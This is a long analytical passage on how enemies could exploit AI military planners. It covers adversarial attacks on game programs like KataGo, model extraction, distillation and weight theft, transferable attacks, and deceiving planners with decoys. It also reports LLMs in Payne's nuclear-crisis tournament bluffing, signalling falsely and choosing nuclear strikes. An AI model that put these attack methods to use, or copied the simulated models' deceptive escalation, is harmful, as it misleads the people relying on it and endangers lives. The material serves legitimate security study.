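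In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) studied Legends of Code and Magic, a card game in which players can't see each other's hands. The champion program, ByteRL, chooses its moves without looking ahead. Rubin repeated an earlier attack on ByteRL by training an opponent against a frozen copy of it, and the opponent eventually won about 90% of games. Rubin's own program plays roughly as well as ByteRL but searches before it moves, and the same attack beat it in only 62% to 69% of games. Adding search helped a lot, but considering 64 possible versions of the hidden cards instead of 16 made the program slightly easier to exploit.

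Generals.io is probably the recent game most like war. Players capture territory and build armies on a map they can only partly see. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program that came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public server. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, so they still won 26% and 36% of their games. Those scores measure play against very good opponents. KataGo's score against professionals would have looked even better, but nobody could have predicted from it what a trained attacker could do.

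### What greater capability changes

Some of the problem goes away as AI improves. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, became increasingly hard for opponents trained against it to exploit as it gained experience. KataGo also became harder to beat with crude methods. An early version playing without search lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random, but by June 2022 no such crude method won even half its games.

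Wang and colleagues suggest that a program that trains against itself will usually find the easy exploits and learn to avoid them, leaving those that depend on positions its practice games rarely reach. By that reasoning, a more capable planner should have fewer weaknesses, and an enemy should have to work harder to find one, but those that remain may still be serious. Ring groups were rare in KataGo's practice, and when one appeared, KataGo could lose a game it had almost won. More thinking time helped only up to a point. The researchers took five positions in which KataGo had made a mistake and let it explore a billion continuations in each, and it still chose a losing move every time.

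A stronger player can be more vulnerable than a weaker one. Midway through its training, the program attacking KataGo started doing better against strong versions and worse against a very early, weak one. After studying the games, the team's expert guessed that the weak version made more defensive moves when it was far ahead, and that some of these happened to save the group, rather than that it understood the danger any better. Good planners, human or otherwise, tend to cut precautions that seem wasteful.

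The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared programs trained for a two-player contest with one that had only practiced the task alone, and the solo-trained program was easier to exploit than almost all the others. A planner that has learned from records of past wars, or from a simulated enemy that never adapts, is similarly vulnerable. Even a highly skilled planner can be beaten if it is predictable, because an attacker who knows that it always guards the northern pass can attack elsewhere.

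### From a board to a war

A real enemy would have none of the advantages that Wang and colleagues' attacker had: about a million practice games without consequences, rules that never changed and an opponent that never learned.

The biggest difference in war is the lack of practice against the AI. Discovering a weakness just by watching takes a long time, even in a tiny game. Li and Huang calculate that if a poker player takes some action 28% of the time instead of the correct 10%, an observer needs around 1,000 relevant observations to be confident that the player is making this mistake. Their program found enough evidence to exploit only 1 of 12 subtly flawed opponents after 800 hands, and 7 of 12 after 5,000. A war offers only a handful of comparable strategic decisions.

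An observer who acts on less evidence can also be fooled. Li and Huang tested programs against an opponent that played badly on purpose at first, then punished anyone who tried to take advantage. A program that didn't limit its risk lost 1.25 chips per hand, while one that did lost 0.009. A military that knows its enemy is studying its planner could set the same trap.

But attackers can do much of their learning beforehand. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained a poker program against a range of opponents, and it learned to use the record of earlier hands to spot and exploit flawed players. Pelrine didn't need a million games either, having learned the ring trick from someone else's attacking program. A person could adapt the idea to unfamiliar programs on the spot, but the attacking program itself won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

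Those percentages are impressive in Go but should worry a general. In the version of the two-pass game where a failed attack loses three times what a successful one gains, the attacker needs to be more than 75% sure before moving. Wang and colleagues knew their success rate because they had measured it over a thousand games. A general staff would be guessing, partly from a simulation that may have flaws, and a plan can succeed in a simulation because of those flaws.

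Updates to a planner make an enemy's guess about it less reliable. The attacker that made the newest KataGo pass won nearly every game against it, but only about 22% against an older version. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 432 differently tuned attackers on six defended programs, and the attackers that did best against one program usually weren't the ones that did best against another. An enemy that had prepared for last month's planner might learn only after attacking that its plan no longer worked.

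An update removes a weakness only if it happens to change whatever causes it. Versions of the ring trick still worked after a year and a half of training aimed at removing it. Repairs can also create new weaknesses. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early also prevented it from passing in certain positions where any move was a mistake, and another attacker learned to set up those positions. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that keep learning during an attack. That might help in a war lasting months, but it would be little help against a surprise attack on the first day.

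The fixed rules of Go mostly helped the defender, so in this respect the comparison with war understates the danger. Nobody can take away a Go player's legal moves mid-game, but an enemy at war can remove a planner's options by destroying a bridge or closing a strait. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) trained an attacker to choose a few of a poker program's options to remove. In the largest game, the program lost 3.00 per hand, compared with 0.63 when options disappeared at random and 0.09 when none did. These were simplified games, and the attacker could interfere more freely than any real enemy. An enemy at war can also try to deceive the planner's sensors and tamper with its data, which the Go attackers never tried.

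Some of the differences between Go and war favor the side using the planner. Losing a ring of stones usually decided the game, but an army can often survive one terrible plan if someone recognizes it in time. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning didn't help with recognizing the danger, because it stayed above 99% until it was nearly too late.

The Go experiments are good evidence that a superhuman planner would have serious weaknesses, because weaknesses are easier to remove in Go than in war. They are much weaker evidence that an enemy could find a weakness and rely on it. That depends on how much the enemy can practice before the war, which in turn depends on whether it can obtain the planner or something that behaves enough like it.

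## Learning and copying a rival's planner

An enemy that can't practice against a rival's planner can practice against a surrogate model, which is a copy or approximation of the planner. The enemy can get one in four main ways: watching how the planner behaves, obtaining the same commercial or open-weight model, training an imitation on the planner's outputs, or stealing the planner's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

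A surrogate can help predict the planner's next recommendation, which under full deference is also the next order. It can also help find situations in which the planner fails, but this takes a closer copy, because the surrogate must share the planner's mistakes as well as its good decisions. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a similar distinction in research on copying models, between "accuracy extraction", which matches a model's answers on natural inputs, and "fidelity extraction", which matches them even on inputs designed to cause errors.

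### Watching what the planner does

Watching the planner requires the least access and usually gives the roughest copy. The observer needs a record of past situations and what the planner did in each. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes one way to turn such a record into a surrogate copy. One program imitates the recorded behavior while a second is trained to distinguish the imitation from the original, which pushes the first to improve. A longer record makes attacks designed on the surrogate more likely to work on the original. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) builds its surrogate only from demonstrations of safe behavior, without querying the target.

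A strategic planner makes only a few major decisions in a war, while a robot can repeat the same task thousands of times in full view. An observer also sees the troop movements that follow the planner's decisions but not the intelligence behind them. If a planner holds back after a border clash, it may have a habit of restraint, or it may have data showing that ammunition is low. An observer is therefore more likely to learn a few of the planner's habits than to build a full copy.

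### Payne's nuclear-crisis tournament

Knowing a few of an opponent's habits can be enough to beat it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action that could differ from it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a lead of 5 points won the game immediately. Each model received the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns, plus a fading record of the opponent's worst deceptions,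 but nothing from earlier games.

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| Model | Open-ended games (won–lost) | Games with a deadline (won–lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
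| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 mostly signaled restraint and then showed it, and it often failed to carry out the threats it did make. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. In one game, Claude wrote in its reasoning that GPT-5.2 had bluffed about nuclear weapons twice and kept doing less than it signaled. GPT-5.2's stronger nuclear forces didn't help because its opponents didn't expect it to use them. GPT-5.2 often recognized in its reasoning that restraint was inviting escalation, but it rarely changed course.

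In games with a deadline, relying on the same expectations about GPT-5.2 hurt its opponents. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was ahead by 3.98 points. It took an earlier unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening, and predicted a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities and won the game. In another game, GPT-5.2 kept up its usual restraint for 18 turns. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's actions had not matched its words and predicted a purely conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of nuclear strikes, which a rule simulating accidents escalated to all-out nuclear war.

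The open-ended games show that an opponent can exploit a model's habit after watching only a few turns, without access to the model. But a habit learned in one situation can mislead the exploiter in another, as the games with deadlines show. This is a serious problem for a military that hopes to exploit a rival's planner, because it would learn the planner's habits mostly from peacetime and minor crises, then depend on them in a war that the rival might be about to lose.

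Opponents can also miss a visible pattern. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than its signals 70% of the time at middle levels. Its opponents could see this record but didn't adjust. Even Claude, the best forecaster of the three models, predicted its opponent's action to within 50 points on Payne's escalation scale only 66% of the time. Fifty points is the difference between limited economic sanctions and a ground advance.

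The tournament was small. If GPT-5.2's six wins and six losses had fallen at random across its twelve games against other models, it would have lost all four open-ended games about 3% of the time. Payne also didn't vary deadlines separately from scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while some of the deadline games involved a feared first strike or the overthrow of the government, which might make any player more aggressive. A model could also "win" through a nuclear strike that no real government would call a victory. The two lessons don't depend on the models' specific habits, which may be gone now that newer models have replaced all three.

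### Getting the same model

An enemy may be able to download the planner's underlying model instead of building a copy. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes Chinese military requests for systems that use models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies, including a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek releases models openly, so American analysts could run the same ones on their own computers as often as they liked without anyone in China noticing.

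Rivals of the United States could, to some extent, also use a commercial model as a surrogate for a US military planner. Maven has used Claude, which Anthropic sells commercially. Bresnick and Probasco write that even Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. A commercial model is less useful as a surrogate than an open-weight one, because customers don't get the weights, the company can monitor their questions, and the military's version may be different.

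An enemy that knows which model a rival uses can infer something about how the rival's planner is likely to behave. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios. The researchers come from the think tank CSIS and from Scale AI, one of Thunderforge's contractors. On questions about how far to escalate in a crisis, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers, and both of those models are Chinese. The answers differed significantly between models in 27 of the 28 possible pairs.

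On some questions, though, any model would have served as a surrogate for any other. When the scenario was about whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, every model almost always answered no, so an enemy could have predicted the answers without knowing which model its rival used.

### Training an imitation

An enemy that can send questions to a model but can't download it can train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, though researchers often call it model extraction when the owner hasn't agreed to it. *JudgeStealer* (2026) separates attacks that copy a model's behavior from attacks that recover its internal parts, such as weights.

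In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models by extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in millions of exchanges since late 2024. The agencies say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, used proxy services to get around regional restrictions, and spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, quoted in Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), called the allegations groundless and distillation a common and neutral practice.

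If the allegations are right, these companies wanted capable models, which aren't necessarily faithful copies. *Let Them Steal* (2026) cites earlier work in which an imitation outperformed the original on some tests. That result would suit a company, but it would make the imitation less useful to an enemy trying to predict the original's mistakes.

A classified planner would also be much harder to question than a public chatbot. An enemy would need an insider, a compromised account or a similar product that the contractor sells elsewhere, and would then have to ask a great many questions. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each question may look ordinary, but suspicious patterns build up over many of them. An enemy could hide among the millions of customers of a commercial service, but probably not among the few thousand known users of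 a closed network. Distillation is therefore a more realistic way to imitate the commercial model underneath a planner than to imitate the planner itself.

### Stealing the weights

Stolen weights would give an enemy an exact copy of the model as it was on the day of the theft. The enemy could query the copy without limit. It could also study the copy's internal calculations, which the team that beat KataGo didn't need to do. Getting the weights would normally take a break-in or an insider. Researchers have recovered some weights of commercial language models by sending them carefully designed queries, but part of a model isn't enough to run it.

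Thieves who steal all of a planner's weights still lack its instructions, the databases it searches, the software tools it uses and the latest intelligence. They may be able to get some of these too. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) covers methods for getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions. The intelligence is harder to get because it changes every hour.

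### Searching the surrogate for failures

With a surrogate, an enemy could do much of its experimenting before the war. In a simulation, the surrogate would plan for the other side while the enemy tried different opening moves and recorded the surrogate's recommendations. A search program would keep the openings that led to the worst recommendations, vary them slightly and run them again. The enemy would then repeat the most promising openings with other surrogates and different assumptions about the planner's data, to discard any that worked only because of a quirk in one simulation.

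Researchers have built simple versions of some of these steps, mostly to help planners test their own work. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) fixed one side's plan in each of 50 invented scenarios and varied how many responses the other side considered. The fixed plans won 92% of simulated battles when the opponent considered one response, and 82% when it picked the best of eight. However, the program picked responses by a general quality score that didn't depend on the opposing plan. The result shows that an enemy benefits from considering more responses, but not that it can find a particular plan's weak point.

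Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, gave a simulated opponent a model that predicts where the most important enemy units will go, so it could position its defenses and direct its fire accordingly. This opponent's average suppression rate, a measure of how well it countered the plans, was 31.8% higher than that of an opponent following fixed rules. The model predicts how units move once a plan is under way, so an enemy would still need a surrogate of the planner to predict the plan itself.

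Whether this would help in a real war depends on transferability, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines as the tendency of inputs designed to fool one model to fool a different one too. Transferability is high in some fields. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues subtly altered pictures so that AI models would describe a different scene. They designed the changes on three freely available image models, without sending anything to the target models. The pictures fooled ten leading commercial models 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 36.2% and 44.0% for two earlier methods that used the same three image models. Having the targets reason for longer was not a reliable defense and sometimes made the attack more effective.

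Attacks can also transfer between programs that choose actions. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Brown, 2025) tested attacks that altered what a robot observed, using controllers that had learned from demonstrations. In the worst case on each of three tasks, attacks designed on a controller trained with one method reduced the success of controllers trained with other methods by 88%, 99% and 100%.

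Strategic traps may transfer less well, because many of them depend on several decisions in a row. If a surrogate correctly predicts 80% of a planner's decisions, and its errors are independent, it will predict five consecutive decisions correctly only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In Go, where a trap takes many moves, the program that beat KataGo rarely beat other superhuman programs. A trap that needs only one wrong decision, such as sending the reserves to the wrong pass, would be much more likely to transfer.

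### When both sides build on one base model

Two militaries could each fine-tune the same base model on their own material. Each would then have a fairly good surrogate for the other's planner without having stolen anything. Distillation could produce a weaker version of this situation. McFaul and Bresnick note that Chinese companies reportedly distilled American models to make some of the models that the Chinese military wants.

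Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily change a model deeply. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model, with a public, general model from the same Llama 3.1 family. Both detect suspicious commands through much the same internal mechanism, so the cybersecurity training mainly strengthened what was already there. An enemy who had studied only the public model would know a lot about the specialized one. But the paper also finds that fine-tuning created new weaknesses, which that enemy couldn't see directly.

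A military that knows its enemy has the base model can prepare for this. *TransferBreaker* (2026) describes a defense for speech recognition in which the developer designs attacks on the public base model, as an attacker would, and trains the private version to resist them. This protected the private model against such attacks much better than standard adversarial training did. A planner's developers could try something similar, but they would first need to find attacks that work, and a bad campaign plan is harder to recognize than a misheard word.

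If two rival militaries build their planners on the same base model, each can predict the other equally well, so the shared model doesn't automatically favor either side. But if only one of them defers fully to its planner, the shared model puts that side at a disadvantage. Its rival can run the model to predict its orders, while its own predictions fail whenever a human overrules the rival's planner.

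If both sides defer fully to the same model, the outcome may depend heavily on which model it is. When Payne had Claude play itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and was over by turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signaling. These were single games in different scenarios, but they suggest that two identical planners could restrain each other or escalate very quickly.

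### What limits a surrogate

Even a surrogate built on the right model could badly mispredict the real planner if the enemy does not know what instructions and other inputs the planner receives. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, models in otherwise identical situations chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 percentage points. Language can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every simulation in English, and Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

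A surrogate goes out of date when the rival updates its planner, just as updates to KataGo made attacks on it less reliable. A planner can also change without a new model if its instructions or databases change.

Random variation in a planner's answers limits how well even a perfect copy can predict them. In the escalation scenarios, models gave the same answer in all five runs of a prompt only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, a model's five answers to the same prompt included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. If a planner recommends one option 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, an enemy that runs an exact copy once will predict the recommendation correctly 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If the enemy runs the copy many times and predicts the more common answer, it will be right 80% of the time.

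That difference could decide whether an attack is worthwhile. When failure was costly, the attacker in the two-pass game needed to be more than 75% sure, which would take many runs rather than one. The variation could also be smaller in practice. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows randomness and shuffled the order of the options each time. A headquarters might prefer a planner that always gives the same answer to the same question, which would make it easier to predict.

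Finally, the rival may be misleading the observer on purpose. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to subtly alter the answers they give customers suspected of distillation. The agencies say the Chinese companies already check answer quality to detect such countermeasures. *Let Them Steal* proposes a honeypot, a trap for anyone trying to copy the model. A military could similarly mislead observers through its behavior, for example by always reinforcing the north in exercises and sending its forces south in a war. Full deference makes this harder, because commanders who always follow the planner can't fake a habit themselves. Someone would have to build the deception into the planner or give it different instructions for exercises.

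A surrogate can only show how the planner would respond to a given set of reports, and in a war the enemy won't know most of the reports the real planner receives. The enemy can partly get around this limit by creating some of those reports itself.

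## Deceiving an AI planner with false evidence

An enemy can deceive an AI planner without access to its files or training data, because even accurate reports can lead the planner to a false conclusion. If an army parks inflatable tanks in a field, an accurate, unaltered satellite photo could lead the planner to count them as real. If the army marches a real division north by day and back by night, accurate reports of the daytime march could lead the planner to conclude wrongly that the attack will come from the north.

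### Raising doubt and creating false confidence

The U.S. Army field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) says a deception succeeds only if the false belief leads the enemy to act in a way that helps the deceiver, such as by keeping tanks in reserve far from the real attack. The enemy's satellites, spies and newspapers are "conduits" that carry the false story to whoever makes the decision.

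Deceivers can convey the false story in several ways. A feint is a real attack that draws attention away from the main one. A demonstration is a show of force without fighting. A display places fake objects, such as dummy vehicles, where the enemy will see them. A ruse usually lets the enemy collect false information, such as scripted radio traffic.

The manual divides deception into two types. Ambiguity-increasing deception gives the enemy several plausible stories to make them delay or spread their forces too thin. This tends to work on indecisive commanders who avoid risk. Ambiguity-decreasing deception persuades the enemy of one false story and leaves them "especially certain and very wrong." It often works on strong-minded commanders, but it is harder to plan because the deceiver needs detailed knowledge of how the enemy collects and interprets information.

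Deception usually works best when it confirms what the target already expects. The manual calls this Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general who encouraged a Union commander's mistaken belief that he faced a larger army. In 1944 the Allies learned that Hitler and his senior advisers expected an invasion at the Pas-de-Calais. The Allies reinforced that expectation, and the Germans had trouble reacting to the actual landings in Normandy.

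*Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) explains the principle through psychology. People tend to see what they expect. Reports usually arrive one at a time, and no single report seems strong enough to overturn an estimate. Once analysts have put the estimate in writing, they and their organization also have a stake in it. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit one of its double agents so that the others would look more reliable to the Germans. The Germans kept believing the agent was loyal to them, however blatantly the agent misbehaved.

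These are human weaknesses, but Magruder's principle would apply even to a perfectly rational machine. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 70% chance that an attack will come through the northern of two passes. The strength of a report is how many times more likely it is to appear before an attack through the pass it points to than before an attack through the other. A deceiver needs false evidence with a strength of about 3.9 to raise the planner's confidence in a northern attack to 90%, which moves the odds from 7:3 to 9:1, but a strength of 21 to make it 90% confident of a southern attack, which moves the odds from 3:7 to 9:1. A deceiver with a good surrogate could find out which pass the planner thinks more likely before staging any evidence.

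### What changes when the target is a machine

When a commander fully defers to the planner, the planner effectively makes the decision, so the commander's temperament matters much less to a deceiver. The deceiver needs to know what the planner senses, how it weighs its sources and how it infers intent.

A decoy has to match what the sensors measure, which may be quite different from what a person would notice. Russia sends foam and wooden drones along with armed ones in its attacks on Ukraine. According to *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026), each decoy carries a Luneburg lens, which makes it look enough like an armed drone on radar for defenders to treat it as a threat.

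AI could help design such signatures. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) suggests using generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to detect them, and each improves by competing with the other. These networks can also produce images that make no sense to either people or machines, which might make the enemy more uncertain. A military could also mix fakes into its own radio traffic to make it harder for the enemy to collect genuine examples for training a detector.

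An AI planner will be overconfident if it treats related sources as independent. Suppose it starts with even odds between the two passages, then receives a satellite image, a radio intercept and a social media post, each of which would on its own multiply the odds favoring the northern passage by 4. If the three are independent, the odds become 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), or about 98%. But if one deception team would have staged either all three or none, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds should be only 4 to 1, or 80%.

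The Army manual calls this problem Jones' dilemma, after the British scientist R. V. Jones. Deception becomes harder as the target gets more sources to check the story against, but the more of those sources the deceiver manipulates, the more likely the target is to believe it. A planner that wrongly treats its sources as independent will become more confident in the false story as the enemy manipulates more of them.

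Sensors can't measure intent, so an AI planner has to infer it from troop positions, supplies and past behavior. A deceiver can exploit this by establishing a pattern and then breaking it. In early 1942, Germany jammed British radar at the same time every day until the operators blamed the interference on the atmosphere, and three German warships then escaped from the French port of Brest. Egypt used repeated mobilizations in a similar way before attacking Israel in 1973. A planner that learns what is normal from recent data could also wrongly expect a pattern to continue. Gemini made this mistake in Payne's tournament after GPT-5.2's long restraint, although GPT-5.2 may not have planned that restraint as a deception.

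How much weight the planner should give a report also depends on how often the enemy fakes that kind of evidence. Suppose troops gather in the north before 90% of northern attacks and 10% of southern ones. If the planner starts from even odds and troops gather in the north, it should assign a 90% probability to a northern attack. If the enemy starts using feints, so that troops also gather in the north before 60% of southern attacks, that probability should fall to 60%. A planner using the correct rate of feints would still sometimes be wrong, but it wouldn't be overconfident. However, the rate in past wars or exercises may be a poor estimate of the rate in the next war, especially if the enemy knows which rate the planner uses.

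### Misleading an assessment and fooling a classifier

A lot of research on fooling AI concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. An attacker might paint a truck so that a classifier labels it a bus, but a person looking at the picture can usually see that the label is wrong.

Misleading a strategic assessment normally takes more work than planting a single false label, which changes little because the assessment may draw on hundreds of reports over several weeks. The deceiver has to keep the story consistent across many sources and suppress whatever contradicts it, using troops, fuel and time that could have gone into the real attack. Geist and Blumenthal note that commanders have often hesitated to take this risk, because a deception that the enemy sees through is worse than useless.

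A false assessment is also harder to correct than a faked report, since every report behind it can be genuine. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) says that before invading Russia's Kursk region in 2024, Ukraine encouraged both Russia and its own allies to believe it couldn't mount a large offensive. Software that detects faked images wouldn't have corrected that belief, because the belief was about what Ukraine could do next.

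### A Chinese exercise

The clearest published example of decoys defeating AI-assisted targeting comes from Zhurihe, a Chinese army training base in the Gobi Desert. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a night exercise in which the Blue Force tried to destroy the Red Force's artillery. The strike seemed to succeed, but when Blue started moving its guns to avoid return fire, exercise control stopped the exercise and announced that more than half of Blue's firing units had already been destroyed.

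The Red commander explained afterwards that the range was full of decoy guns and "professional stand-ins," which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed its fire at these decoys, which wasted ammunition and revealed the positions of Blue's own guns to Red. Blue was probably meant to resemble a Western opponent, since Wang reports in *China's PLA commanders come out in force* that the "blue army" at Zhurihe simulates US and NATO commands.

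The winning commander told this story and had reason to make the ruse sound clever. His account doesn't show what the AI contributed, whether officers checked its targets, or whether a staff without AI would have fired at the same decoys. The Jamestown Foundation reports that earlier Red-Blue exercises were criticized as formulaic, with commanders too concerned about winning. The exercise is good evidence that the Chinese military practices deceiving AI-assisted targeting, but much weaker evidence that AI made Blue easier to deceive. It also involved choosing artillery targets, a much narrower task than planning a campaign.

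In combat, fire at decoys can kill nearby civilians. Corn, in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, considers whether the deceiver would share legal responsibility for those deaths and finds no clear answer. The problem is older than AI. On D-Day, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy.

### Lessons from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides better evidence that deception still works on a battlefield full of sensors. In December 2024, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recorded Ukrainian voices. Ryan and Singer report that dozens of ground robots, supported by drones, then attacked where the Russians weren't expecting it and took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the front line.

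Maurin describes a smaller deception near Pokrovsk in January 2025. Ukrainian commanders didn't know whether their side still held a trench that their soldiers were due to occupy. Maurin, who worked in the command post, pretended over the radio to be in the trench and called for help, knowing that the Russians were listening. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers, apparently with a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to search the trench, which revealed that the Russians held it.

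An enemy could probe an AI planner by staging a minor troop movement and watching how the planner's forces respond. If commanders fully deferred to the planner, the response would reveal more about it because they would not have altered its recommendation.

Deception can also work when the target knows it is facing decoys. According to media reports that Maurin cites, unarmed decoys have made up about half of the drones in Russian swarms. Knowing this doesn't help a defender who can't tell which drones are armed. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. Ukraine has responded partly by building interceptor drones that cost about $2,500, so shooting down a decoy can now be cheaper than making one.

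None of these cases shows an AI planner being deceived. Maurin saw people react to the radio call but describes the effect on automated classifiers only as a proposal. A system that has learned from confirmed decoys may recognize the next one, so a false signature might work only for a while. Maurin also founded a company that develops decoys, which gives Maurin a commercial interest in the subject.

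### What WARBENCH measured

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how conflicting reports affect AI's military decisions. It gave nine language models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. Each model acted as a commander and proposed a course of action.

Three language models scored each plan out of 10, with up to 3 points for choosing the right targets, 3 for allocating forces, 2 for timing and 2 for protecting the model's own troops. The researchers averaged the three scores and converted them to a scale from 0 to 1. They then ran the scenarios again in two damaged forms. In one, they removed 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences. In the other, they replaced the same shares of tactical data points with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources.

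Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the original scenarios, at 0.84. Its score fell to 0.74 when 40% of the sentences were missing and to 0.48 when 40% of the data points were contradicted, a drop more than three times as large. The smallest models scored poorly even on the original scenarios, and Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.17 to 0.06 when 40% of the data points were contradicted.

The models seldom became more cautious when the evidence was contradictory. They tended to pick one version of events arbitrarily and ignore the others. Ambiguity-increasing deception is supposed to make a commander hesitate, but a planner that always produces a plan may instead act on one of the stories as if it were true. If the deceiver can work out which story the planner will pick, confusing reports could have much the same effect as a carefully staged lie.

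When a lot of information was missing, the models often fell back on simple measures such as troop numbers. A deceiver could exploit this by hiding information about the terrain and displaying dummy troops.

The scores should be treated with caution because all three judges were among the nine models tested, so Claude Opus 4.6 helped score its own plans. This probably affects the ranking more than the size of the drop, since the same judges scored Claude's plans before and after. Li and colleagues compared models' judgments with those of human experts on 27 scenarios, but for violations of the laws of war, not the quality of tactics.

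It is also unclear how much of the drop reflects poor reasoning. The conflicting reports replaced correct information, so the truth may have been impossible to recover in some scenarios. The experiment tested only models, so we don't know whether human officers would have done better. And 40% of sentences may contain a different amount of information than 40% of data points.

Li and colleagues placed the contradictions at random, whereas a real deceiver would choose which facts to change and make the false ones support a single story. Few enemies could falsify 40% of what a military knows, but a deceiver this selective might not need to falsify that much.

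WARBENCH also tests only tactical decisions. When a historical conflict was very large or lasted for years, the researchers used one local engagement from it. They ran the tests in January and February 2026, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones they tested. Letting models reason at length before answering raised decision quality by only 0.02 on average. That comparison used the undamaged scenarios, so it doesn't show whether longer reasoning helps a model deal with contradictions.

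### Whether more data would help

More sensors may not protect the planner from deception. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in the book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that more data can't be relied on to remove uncertainty in war. The book is mainly about whether AI could find an enemy's hidden nuclear forces, such as submarines and mobile missile launchers. Lin (2025) sets out Geist's two main reasons in a review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer*.

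The first is that data may be unreliable. The planner therefore needs a theory about which reports to ignore, and it can't get that theory from the data alone, because the data used to test it could be unreliable too. The assumed rate of feints in the earlier example is such a theory. If that rate is wrong, extra reports of troops in the north will make the planner more confident without making it more accurate.

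The second reason is computational. Many possible battlefields could produce the same sensor readings. More data can rule some out, but the computing power needed to work out which remain may grow faster than anyone can supply it. For example, if each of 20 radar contacts could be real or a decoy, there are about a million combinations. With 30 contacts, there are about a billion.

Lin admires the book but gives two reasons why the computational problem may be manageable. The result applies to the worst possible battlefield, and commanders may face only easier ones. Software can also look for an approximate answer, which often takes far less computation. Such an answer can be guaranteed to be within, say, a factor of two of the best one, but only if the designers' assumptions about the problem are correct.

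Both replies are weaker when an enemy chooses the situation, because it will try to create the cases that the designers thought would never occur. Geist and Blumenthal suggested in 2019 that deceivers might exploit flaws in approximate methods. But a strategic planner doesn't usually need to locate every missile launcher. It may only need to know roughly where the enemy's main force is, which is much easier to calculate. The argument about unreliable data therefore applies to strategic planning better than the argument about computation does.

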